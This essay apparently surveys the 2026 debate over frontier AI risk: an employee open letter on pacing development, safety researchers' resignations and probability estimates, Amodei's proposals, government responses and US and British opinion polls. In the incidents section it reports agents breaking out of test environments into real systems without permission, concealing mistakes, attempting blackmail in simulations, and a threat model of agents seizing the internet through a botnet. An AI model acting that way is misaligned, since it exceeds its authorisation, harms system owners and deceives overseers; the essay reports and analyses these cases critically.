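On July 28, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI models published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from those companies. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed.

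The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. They wanted the tools to exist but left open when anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, conveyed this by adding "if it ever becomes necessary". A CNN report, carried as 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), turned the request into a call to slow AI down. The 2023 Statement's own press release had strengthened that statement in much the same way.

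Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A company that slowed down alone would let a rival take the lead, but none would lose its place if they all slowed down. Companies can't rely on each other's promises to slow down unless they can check them, which is probably why the signatories asked for tools and a government's help.

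Insiders had given warnings before the July letter. Three company heads signed the 2023 Statement, and several researchers left OpenAI in 2024 over safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay that Amodei published in January 2026 on the danger of civilization-level damage. The July letter was different because more than a thousand current employees signed it, including some with authority over training runs. Few signatories of the 2023 pause letter had that authority.

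Sam Altman's change of position is easier to trace to the break-in than to the letter. In 2023 he complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance. After July he said that the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. OpenAI's formal statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was more guarded. It said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not require OpenAI to do anything yet.

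### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computation-heavy stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but thought they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

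Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports most of Coxon's thread. Coxon said colleagues truly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. The thread is mostly testimony about what people believe and how companies behave, and it gave outsiders little new evidence about AI systems themselves.

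The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, confirmed part of that testimony under his own name. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. This admission is better evidence than his estimate, because he is in a very good position to know whether his company has a plan, while a probability of extinction is a judgment about an event nobody has seen. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, and that he rated the risk from current models as low.

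The posts were widely viewed. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put Coxon's at 100 million views by September 10. Three days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, put the count at 169 million, 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn in 2024. One person can view a post many times, so these counts don't measure the number of readers.

Many of these people were hearing of p(doom) for the first time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observed that a researcher may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, while the public hears a safety alarm. It compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who says before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The analogy explains the alarm well, but it makes the number seem better supported than it is, because aircraft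 engineers get their failure rates from millions of flights and AI researchers have no comparable data.

Paul Christiano published his warning on the same day as Hubinger, while joining OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He would sit on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of its commercial arm.

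Christiano's short statement contains more argument than the other two combined. He began with the feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research. Once that happened, he thought, the field might make more progress on algorithms in six months than it had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected this to produce superintelligence. He also shared Bengio's fear that agents trained to collect reward could start seeking power, and thought recent incidents had shown that this was "not just a theoretical possibility". If people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

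In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. If the first year passes safely, the risk over the next two is about 11.5% combined, or almost 6% a year, so he expected the yearly risk to rise. These figures are hard to compare with his 2023 ones, which had no fixed dates. They show that he thought the danger was close, but not whether he thought the overall risk was larger than he had in 2023.

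### Amodei's case for slowing down

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the July break-in had shown what badly aligned agents might do. The loss he feared would be catastrophic but not existential: within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

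Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. His reason, which Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, was that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime.

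In 2023 the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement about priorities but not a call for a pause. In 2026 Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. The argument had moved from how much attention the risk deserved to how fast companies should develop AI. However, Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so he was still asking for less than the signers of the pause letter had.

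He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period, he said, could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and studying them to understand dangerous AI was like studying human psychology in bacteria. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but much weaker for coordination, which makes up two of his own three steps. The Future of Life Institute had wanted companies to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, and three years of practice at that would have been useful in 2026.

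Amodei also replied to Coxon that he agreed with him much more than he disagreed. paddo concluded that the two men had never differed over the facts. They differed over one hypothetical question, whether the world is safer with a relatively careful company near the front of the race. Amodei thinks so. Coxon called that reasoning a "hubristic gamble" and thought the decision did not belong in a company's internal chat channels. Neither can test his answer, since nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic.

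### Incidents as evidence

Reports of other incidents soon followed the break-in. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models had reached the internet from outside test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Google acknowledged that its Gemini agents had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, and on September 16 OpenAI reported six further cases of unexpected behavior, including agents that concealed mistakes. NDTV Profit mentions both disclosures in its report on an interview with Hinton, who said that agents were now good enough at breaking into other accounts to serve as "a stark warning".

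These events support the control premise better than any thought experiment. They show that an agent pursuing a goal can do harmful things nobody asked for, and that its developers may not notice in time. But they have clear limits as evidence. Several happened in tests of hacking ability, and a program assigned to hack that then attacks a real target has strayed much less from its task than a bookkeeping program that did the same. Anthropic had switched off its models' usual safeguards for the tests, and the test environments had setup errors. Amodei concedes that the July break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

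The inference from these incidents to a catastrophe depends on the assumption, which Amodei states openly, that a later group of agents would be more capable and about as badly aligned. Developers might instead improve alignment along with capability, partly by learning from the incidents. Or more capable agents might only get better at hiding their faults, as METR had warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents do not show which is more likely.

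Press reports often describe real break-ins alongside simulations. Financial Express mentions models that attempted blackmail in simulated environments, and rightly says that these tests don't show that today's systems can escape into the real world. A reader who remembers only that "an AI blackmailed someone" believes more than the experiment supports.

Accounts also differed over who was to blame. CBS News wrote that the model "went rogue" and hacked Hugging Face on its own. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the hacks might reflect either uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, and called the distinction irrelevant to his point. But it affects the remedy, as Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had argued in 2023, because a carelessly built test may call for inspections and fines more than for alignment research.

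David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in early October, calling the company's culture "broken". He said that AI companies should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backup systems that one human error cannot cause a disaster. NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* reports his departure and that of Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years.

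### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In a *Guardian* interview reported by the Hungarian news site 444, Hinton compared the summer's incidents with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and said that AI's Chernobyl might come "this year or next". He meant something like a worldwide power failure caused by an AI attack, or a hack that shut down global payments for a week. He said people would recover and world leaders other than Donald Trump would come to their senses.

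The first half of the comparison fits in one important respect, because the July break-in, like the 1979 reactor accident, did people little direct harm but changed the debate about the industry. But American reactors already needed a federal license in 1979, so there was a regulator to tighten the rules, whereas AI companies need no such license to train a model. Engineers in 1979 also understood how a reactor core melts, while experts still disagree about whether misbehaving AI agents are an early stage of anything worse.

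Chernobyl is a less reassuring precedent than Hinton suggests. The United States tightened its nuclear rules after Three Mile Island, but a Soviet reactor exploded seven years later, because one country does not have to act on the lessons of another's accident. This supports Amodei's case for international agreement and also casts doubt on the hope that a disaster makes leaders sensible. A government whose payment system had collapsed might rush to build stronger cyberweapons.

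Hinton describes the AI Chernobyl he predicts as a catastrophe, not an existential loss. It would not require AI to escape human control, since criminals or a hostile state could cause the same blackout with a system that follows their instructions. If nothing like it has happened by the end of 2027, Hinton will have been wrong about the date, as he was in his forecast about radiologists.

Christiano may have prompted Hinton to think about shorter timelines, but the evidence for this is poor. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying the *Daily Mail*, reports that Hinton attended a lecture by Christiano in Toronto before addressing European leaders in Dublin. Hinton said he usually warned of machines smarter than people within ten years, whereas Christiano spoke of the next 18 months, which Hinton called "terrifying".

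In his own statement of September 9, however, Christiano gave 18 months as OpenAI's prediction of when AI might be able to automate AI research completely. He called his own forecast extremely uncertain and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He may have been more definite in the lecture, but his published statement does not contain the forecast that reportedly frightened Hinton so much. Even if the forecast did frighten Hinton, he may not have adopted it. The report is best treated as a sign that warnings now spread among the people who give them, not as a documented change in Hinton's estimate.

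### Zero percent and 10% to 20%

On September 20 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific. He accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but thought companies should deal with them through engineering. Hinton answered in the interview with NDTV that he put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10% to 20%, which he called more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

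The two men were talking about different outcomes and periods, although headlines presented their statements as a direct contradiction. The table shows these differences and includes the other estimates that journalists quoted that month.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
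| Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hinton (2024) | Human extinction | Thirty years | 10% to 20% |
| Hinton (2026) | Catastrophic harm | Not stated | 10% to 20% |
| Huang | The end of the world | By 2030 | 0% |

If Hinton's thirty-year figures still represent his view and the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction in the four years to the end of 2030 is about 1.4% to 3%. The chance is lower if most of the danger comes in later decades, when machines are more capable. Someone could therefore hold Hinton's view and think Huang is nearly right about 2030. NDTV gave the 10% to 20% as the risk over the next decade instead, which would roughly triple the annual risk.

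In his interview with Ezra Klein, Huang said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, 2026). He was right, and Hinton had already admitted as much. A scientific estimate of a risk normally rests on a count of past failures or a tested model of how failures occur, and Hinton has neither for machines that nobody has built.

Huang's figure of zero fails the same test. When something has been tried *n* times without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 safe trials, the limit is about 1%. Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligent machine, so *n* is zero and the rule sets no limit. Huang could reply that no such machine will exist by 2030, but that is a forecast about technology, and such forecasts have a poor record, whether they predict that a technology will arrive or that it won't.

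Someone who assigns the danger a probability of exactly zero should not change that estimate whatever the evidence. Someone who starts at even 0.1%, by contrast, should move to about 2% after seeing evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Huang was probably speaking loosely and meant that the risk was too small to worry about. That is a respectable position, but it needs a supporting argument, as does Hinton's view that the risk is large enough to worry about.

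If 2030 ends without a disaster, people will learn very little about who was right, because Huang was certain of that outcome and, on the calculation above, Hinton should have put its probability at 97% or more.

On CNN, Hinton replied that nobody could calculate the risk from a technology that had never existed, and that even a fairly small chance of extinction deserved serious attention. He kept his conclusion without relying on a numerical estimate. Huw Price's argument about low bars explains how that can work, since Hinton only has to show that the risk is not tiny to justify taking it seriously. The incidents of 2026 and the arguments about goals give some support for that claim, though other experts find them unpersuasive.

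The reply does less to show how cautious people should be, because nobody can show that the probability is high enough to justify a long delay if nobody can calculate it. Huang said that development should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", a statement Hinton could accept in full. In practice, they disagree about who decides how fast that is, and Huang trusts companies and existing law with the decision much more than Hinton does.

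### Who gains from a warning

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had led people to accuse it of hype and regulatory capture, the two main charges of 2023. Calling a product dangerous also advertises it as powerful, and costly regulation hurts small rivals most. A $10 million annual safety audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but half from one that brings in $20 million. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay as a "positioning statement" along these lines. Ojha rejected the charge in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* and saw Amodei as someone who felt obliged to describe what he thought was coming.

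By September the objection had shifted to Anthropic, because the company was weeks away from going public at a valuation that Axios said could reach $2 trillion. Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as "fear marketing". According to NDTV, the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, suggested that company leaders might want a high valuation before the share sale, or that AI development might have slowed down and they needed an excuse.

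METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving faster is evidence against Burry's second explanation, which is a claim about progress. The first is harder to assess. Investors may pay more for a company whose product sounds immensely powerful, but they may pay less for one that says it should slow down, wants government regulation and employs a head of alignment who says the company has no plan. Once the shares trade, economists could measure how their price responds to new warnings.

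A coordinated slowdown could also benefit the leading companies. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics can reasonably point out that slowing everyone down while preserving their relative positions benefits the leader most. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* similarly called the plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

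Huang said the companies were not asking for more laws but "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He was partly right, since Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support, and competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. But Huang was wrong that the companies wanted no new laws, because Amodei had called on governments to require other companies to accept embedded evaluators.

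The best evidence against the charge that warnings are a sales technique comes from researchers who gave up equity when they left, because people who forfeit that much money probably believe what they say. Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, giving up shares just before a sale that might have made them very valuable. He also accused the company by name, which is unlikely to have been meant as promotion. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because accepting it would have meant signing an agreement not to criticize the company.

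Coxon's sacrifice is little evidence that Amodei and the other executives who stayed are sincere. A resignation can also bring fame and offers of other work.

The skeptics also have interests at stake. Hinton repeatedly said that Huang wants to sell more chips. Mark Zuckerberg, who also opposed a slowdown, runs a company that is trying to catch up with the leaders. Hinton also criticized executives on his own side of the argument. He told *The Guardian* that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understood the risks and did not care because they wanted the money, although Altman and Musk had just endorsed pacing. He offered no more evidence for this than Huang did for his claim about "ulterior reasons".

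Christiano suggested the better standard of judging every developer by behavior that outsiders can verify. The record by that standard is mixed. Anthropic gave up some secrecy by letting evaluators in, but it had disclosed in early September that it had not shared its latest model with testing bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, in a case involving work with an outside evaluator.

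### The response in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders accepted the warnings as stated. He proposed a ban on superintelligence and, in the week after Coxon's resignation, arranged a briefing for senators on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers". Few politicians had gone that far in 2023, when most leaders who quoted the Statement also offered reassurance.

President Trump rejected the warnings, calling the fears "a hoax" and saying that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. He wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS", and on September 19 he announced an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force. He also started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", using researchers' term for the technology they feared to describe something to be won. He framed the problem as losing to China and the solution as moving faster. Hinton replied that nobody would win a race to superintelligence,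 just as nobody would win a global nuclear war.

On September 29 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, but the Associated Press reported that it was a promise by the companies to police themselves. It settled so little that Huang and Amodei could both support it. Hinton objected that nobody could rely on companies to regulate themselves when so much money was involved. On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose first stated aim was to keep America in the lead.

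The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and he later wrote that it "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. The warnings may have helped bring about the accord, as may the break-ins themselves or the companies' wish to prevent stricter rules. Nothing in Trump's stated reasons suggests that Coxon or Hinton persuaded him. Hinton blamed the lack of political pushback on Huang, who in his view had "Trump's ear", and on companies' fear of offending the president.

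### Fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned his proposals into an outline for legislation. He wanted laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the general pace of development. He also objected to the way people talk about p(doom). He wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

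The criticism of a bare percentage is fair, because an estimate of 10% usually includes an unstated guess about how careful people will be. But it does not follow that care is enough, and Zvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 3) that Amodei asserted this without arguing for it. Zvi agreed that safeguards solve most problems with current systems, but doubted that they would do the same for superintelligence. He also thought that a company racing to set a good example still speeds up the race.

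Amodei's most concrete promise was that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician, was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After Amodei's first essay, he had compared Anthropic to a driver going 90 kilometers an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. After the second essay, he revised the driver's proposed speed to 85 kilometers an hour.

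The arithmetic supports Häggström. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With a 14-day wait per model, Anthropic would have to train 26 frontier models to gain one year, and its older models could continue the research during each wait. A longer delay by Anthropic alone would run into the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in July, and by early December no other company had to wait at all.

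## Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

Five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, pollsters began asking Americans whether AI would destroy humanity. By the end of September 2026, three national polls had found that most Americans were worried, though it is harder to tell whether the warnings caused their worry.

### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The summary line of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) omitted "at least" and said that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", an answer only 26% had chosen. On policy, 48% favored pausing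 AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know.

YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS News from September 16 to 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people from September 24 to 27, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI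 agents acting on their own. The public was more worried about misuse even though that month's best-known warnings had been mainly about loss of control.

The three polls give very different impressions of how many people wanted to halt AI development. CBS News found very few, Quinnipiac 30% and Politico 48%, all within two weeks. Quinnipiac's four options included slowing down (47%) and stopping powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated" (30%). People who want a slowdown can choose it from that list, but they would probably choose a pause if the only alternative were continuing. A British poll that month offered temporary and permanent halts as separate answers. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until better safeguards existed and 18% wanted to stop their development altogether.

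### Why the results cannot be subtracted

Comparing polls from before and after the September warnings does not reliably measure their effect, because the result depends on which later poll is used and which answers are counted. In October 2025, a Yahoo and YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Politico's figure eleven months later was 63%, a rise of 10 points, but it included people who called the risk "moderate". Counting only Politico's two strongest answers gives 37%, a fall of 16 points. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% would imply a rise of 20 points.

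A poll taken between those dates shows the problem more clearly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed by the magazine *The Argument* from May 29 to June 3 said AI was likely to cause human extinction. If these polls were comparable, the share of Americans who expected the end of humanity would have halved between October and June, then more than doubled by September.

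| Poll | Dates | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain | May 29 to June 3, 2026 | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First | September 13 to 15, 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
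| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24 to 27, 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone who has believed for two years that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity would count as unworried in the first two rows, because she would not call that outcome likely, but as worried in the last two, because she is concerned about it and considers 10% at least a moderate risk for something so terrible. Subtracting an early row from a later one would therefore count her as a convert, even though she has not changed her mind.

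The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will answer based on how probable the event is, and others based on how bad it would be. YouGov found in 2023 that Americans ranked possible causes of extinction differently by concern than by likelihood. AI ranked near the bottom for likelihood, with 44% of Americans thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion.

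The polls also covered different populations, since *The Argument* surveyed registered voters and the others surveyed adults. Even if they had all used the same question, sampling error would remain. If two polls each have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, a change of less than about five points between them could easily be due to chance.

### Questions asked more than once

A fair comparison requires asking similar samples the same question before and after the warnings. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such data on AI are rare because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

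Quinnipiac has one suitable question, which asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). The share was 55% in a March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and 53% in late September. A rough calculation from the September poll's margin of error gives a change since March of between a seven-point fall and a three-point rise. Pessimism about AI in daily life therefore grew by 11 points in the year before the September warnings, with no noticeable growth after them.

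That result does not show that the warnings failed, because someone can become convinced that AI might kill everyone in the 2030s and still expect it to be useful to them next year. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found in spring 2023 that everyday worry about AI had barely changed after Hinton's resignation and the Statement.

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. It had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, but YouGov found 43% again in June 2025. Concern therefore fell ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, when researchers were issuing some of their most famous warnings, and then regained seven of those points by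 mid-2025. Because the figure varies this much, even a clear rise in September 2026 would be hard to attribute to one month's news.

In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones in the series, because respondents might have been thinking of nuclear or biological weapons instead of AI.

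The September 2026 results point to a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is large, but it came over three years that included new models, the July break-in and the return of a president who champions AI. Part of the split probably predates September, because Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about "a technology" in March, by 46% to 37%.

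If the warnings did contribute, they seem to have affected only some of the people who could have heard them, possibly because people judge a warning partly by what politicians they trust say about it. Bernie Sanders accepted the researchers' claims, while Donald Trump called the fears a hoax. In a poll taken from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, 17% of each side chose the most extreme answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides differed more over a pause, which 58% on the left and 44% on the right favored.

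### Opinion before September

Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was growing among young adults, many of whom feared AI would take jobs.

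Support for slowing down also predated the September polls. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The question differed from those asked in September, so the poll can't show whether support for caution rose or fell. But it does show that a large majority can favor caution without a month of alarming headlines.

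Another round of a 2026 survey may allow a better measurement of the warnings' effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked about 1,300 Americans the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. Annenberg drew its panel by random sampling, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers. If Annenberg repeats the survey after September, the two earlier readings would help show whether opinion was already changing. However, the July readings would largely predate the news of the break-in at Hugging Face, so a later change could be due to that incident rather than the warnings.

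The British poll asked more directly whether the warnings had affected people. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or, more often, were using it less because of the warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34, the figure was about a third. An associate director at Opinium, the polling firm, told LBC that the debate was changing behavior as well as attitudes. That claim goes further than the evidence, because people often misreport what they do and why. People who have just read a question about frightening warnings may also say they responded to them because that seems sensible. The AI companies' usage records would be a good check, since they should show a real fall of that size among young British adults.

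### An evening at Harvard

Surveying the same people before and after a warning avoids the problem of changed questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the most detailed example, reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. The event, on March 11, 2026, began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. Soares co-wrote the book under discussion, and he and Kestin wrote the study.

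The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60% or 60% to 80%, and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one. When Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

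The increases were concentrated among people who had heard less about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense if the arguments were new to the newcomers and the experts had already taken them into account. The last row is weak evidence because it covers only ten experts, so 20% is two people. The sorting is also flawed because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned how much they did not know might have rated their earlier knowledge lower, so some of the "newcomers" could be the people the talk impressed most.

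The attendees chose to come, and the title of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the subject clear, which limits what the study can show about other people. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 attendees already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as had 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. The attendees may have been unusually open to Soares's arguments, but they also had less room to become more worried, so the results could overstate or understate the effect on a typical person.

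Anonymous voting reduced the pressure to please the speaker, but the study had no comparison group, and people asked the same question twice in an evening may reconsider it simply because they have had time to think. Also, 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. If many of them left early because they were unconvinced, those who stayed would look more persuadable than the whole audience.

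Organizers could create a comparison group by assigning seats by lottery. If 400 people applied for 200 places, the organizers could draw names at random and survey all 400 that night. Any difference beyond chance between those who got seats and those who didn't would be due to the event. The applicants would still be self-selected, since they all wanted to hear about catastrophic AI risk.

### Jobs, children and extinction

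People may change their estimate of a risk without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 people on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the results to match the population.

The test used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message about three times. Unlike a rating scale, this method prevents participants from giving every message top marks.

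Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The scale of the disaster alone does not explain its low score, because weapons of mass destruction could also kill enormous numbers of people. Participants may have found it easier to picture a person using a familiar weapon than a machine taking over, which would fit Quinnipiac's later finding that more people worried about misuse than about autonomous agents.

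The ranking is relative, so a message that came last may still have had an effect. With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can also lower a whole theme's average. Trippenbach and colleagues found that this had happened to mental health, where one very unpopular message described AI as "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality. The theme's average was well below zero with that message and about zero without it. Different sentences about extinction might also have done better.

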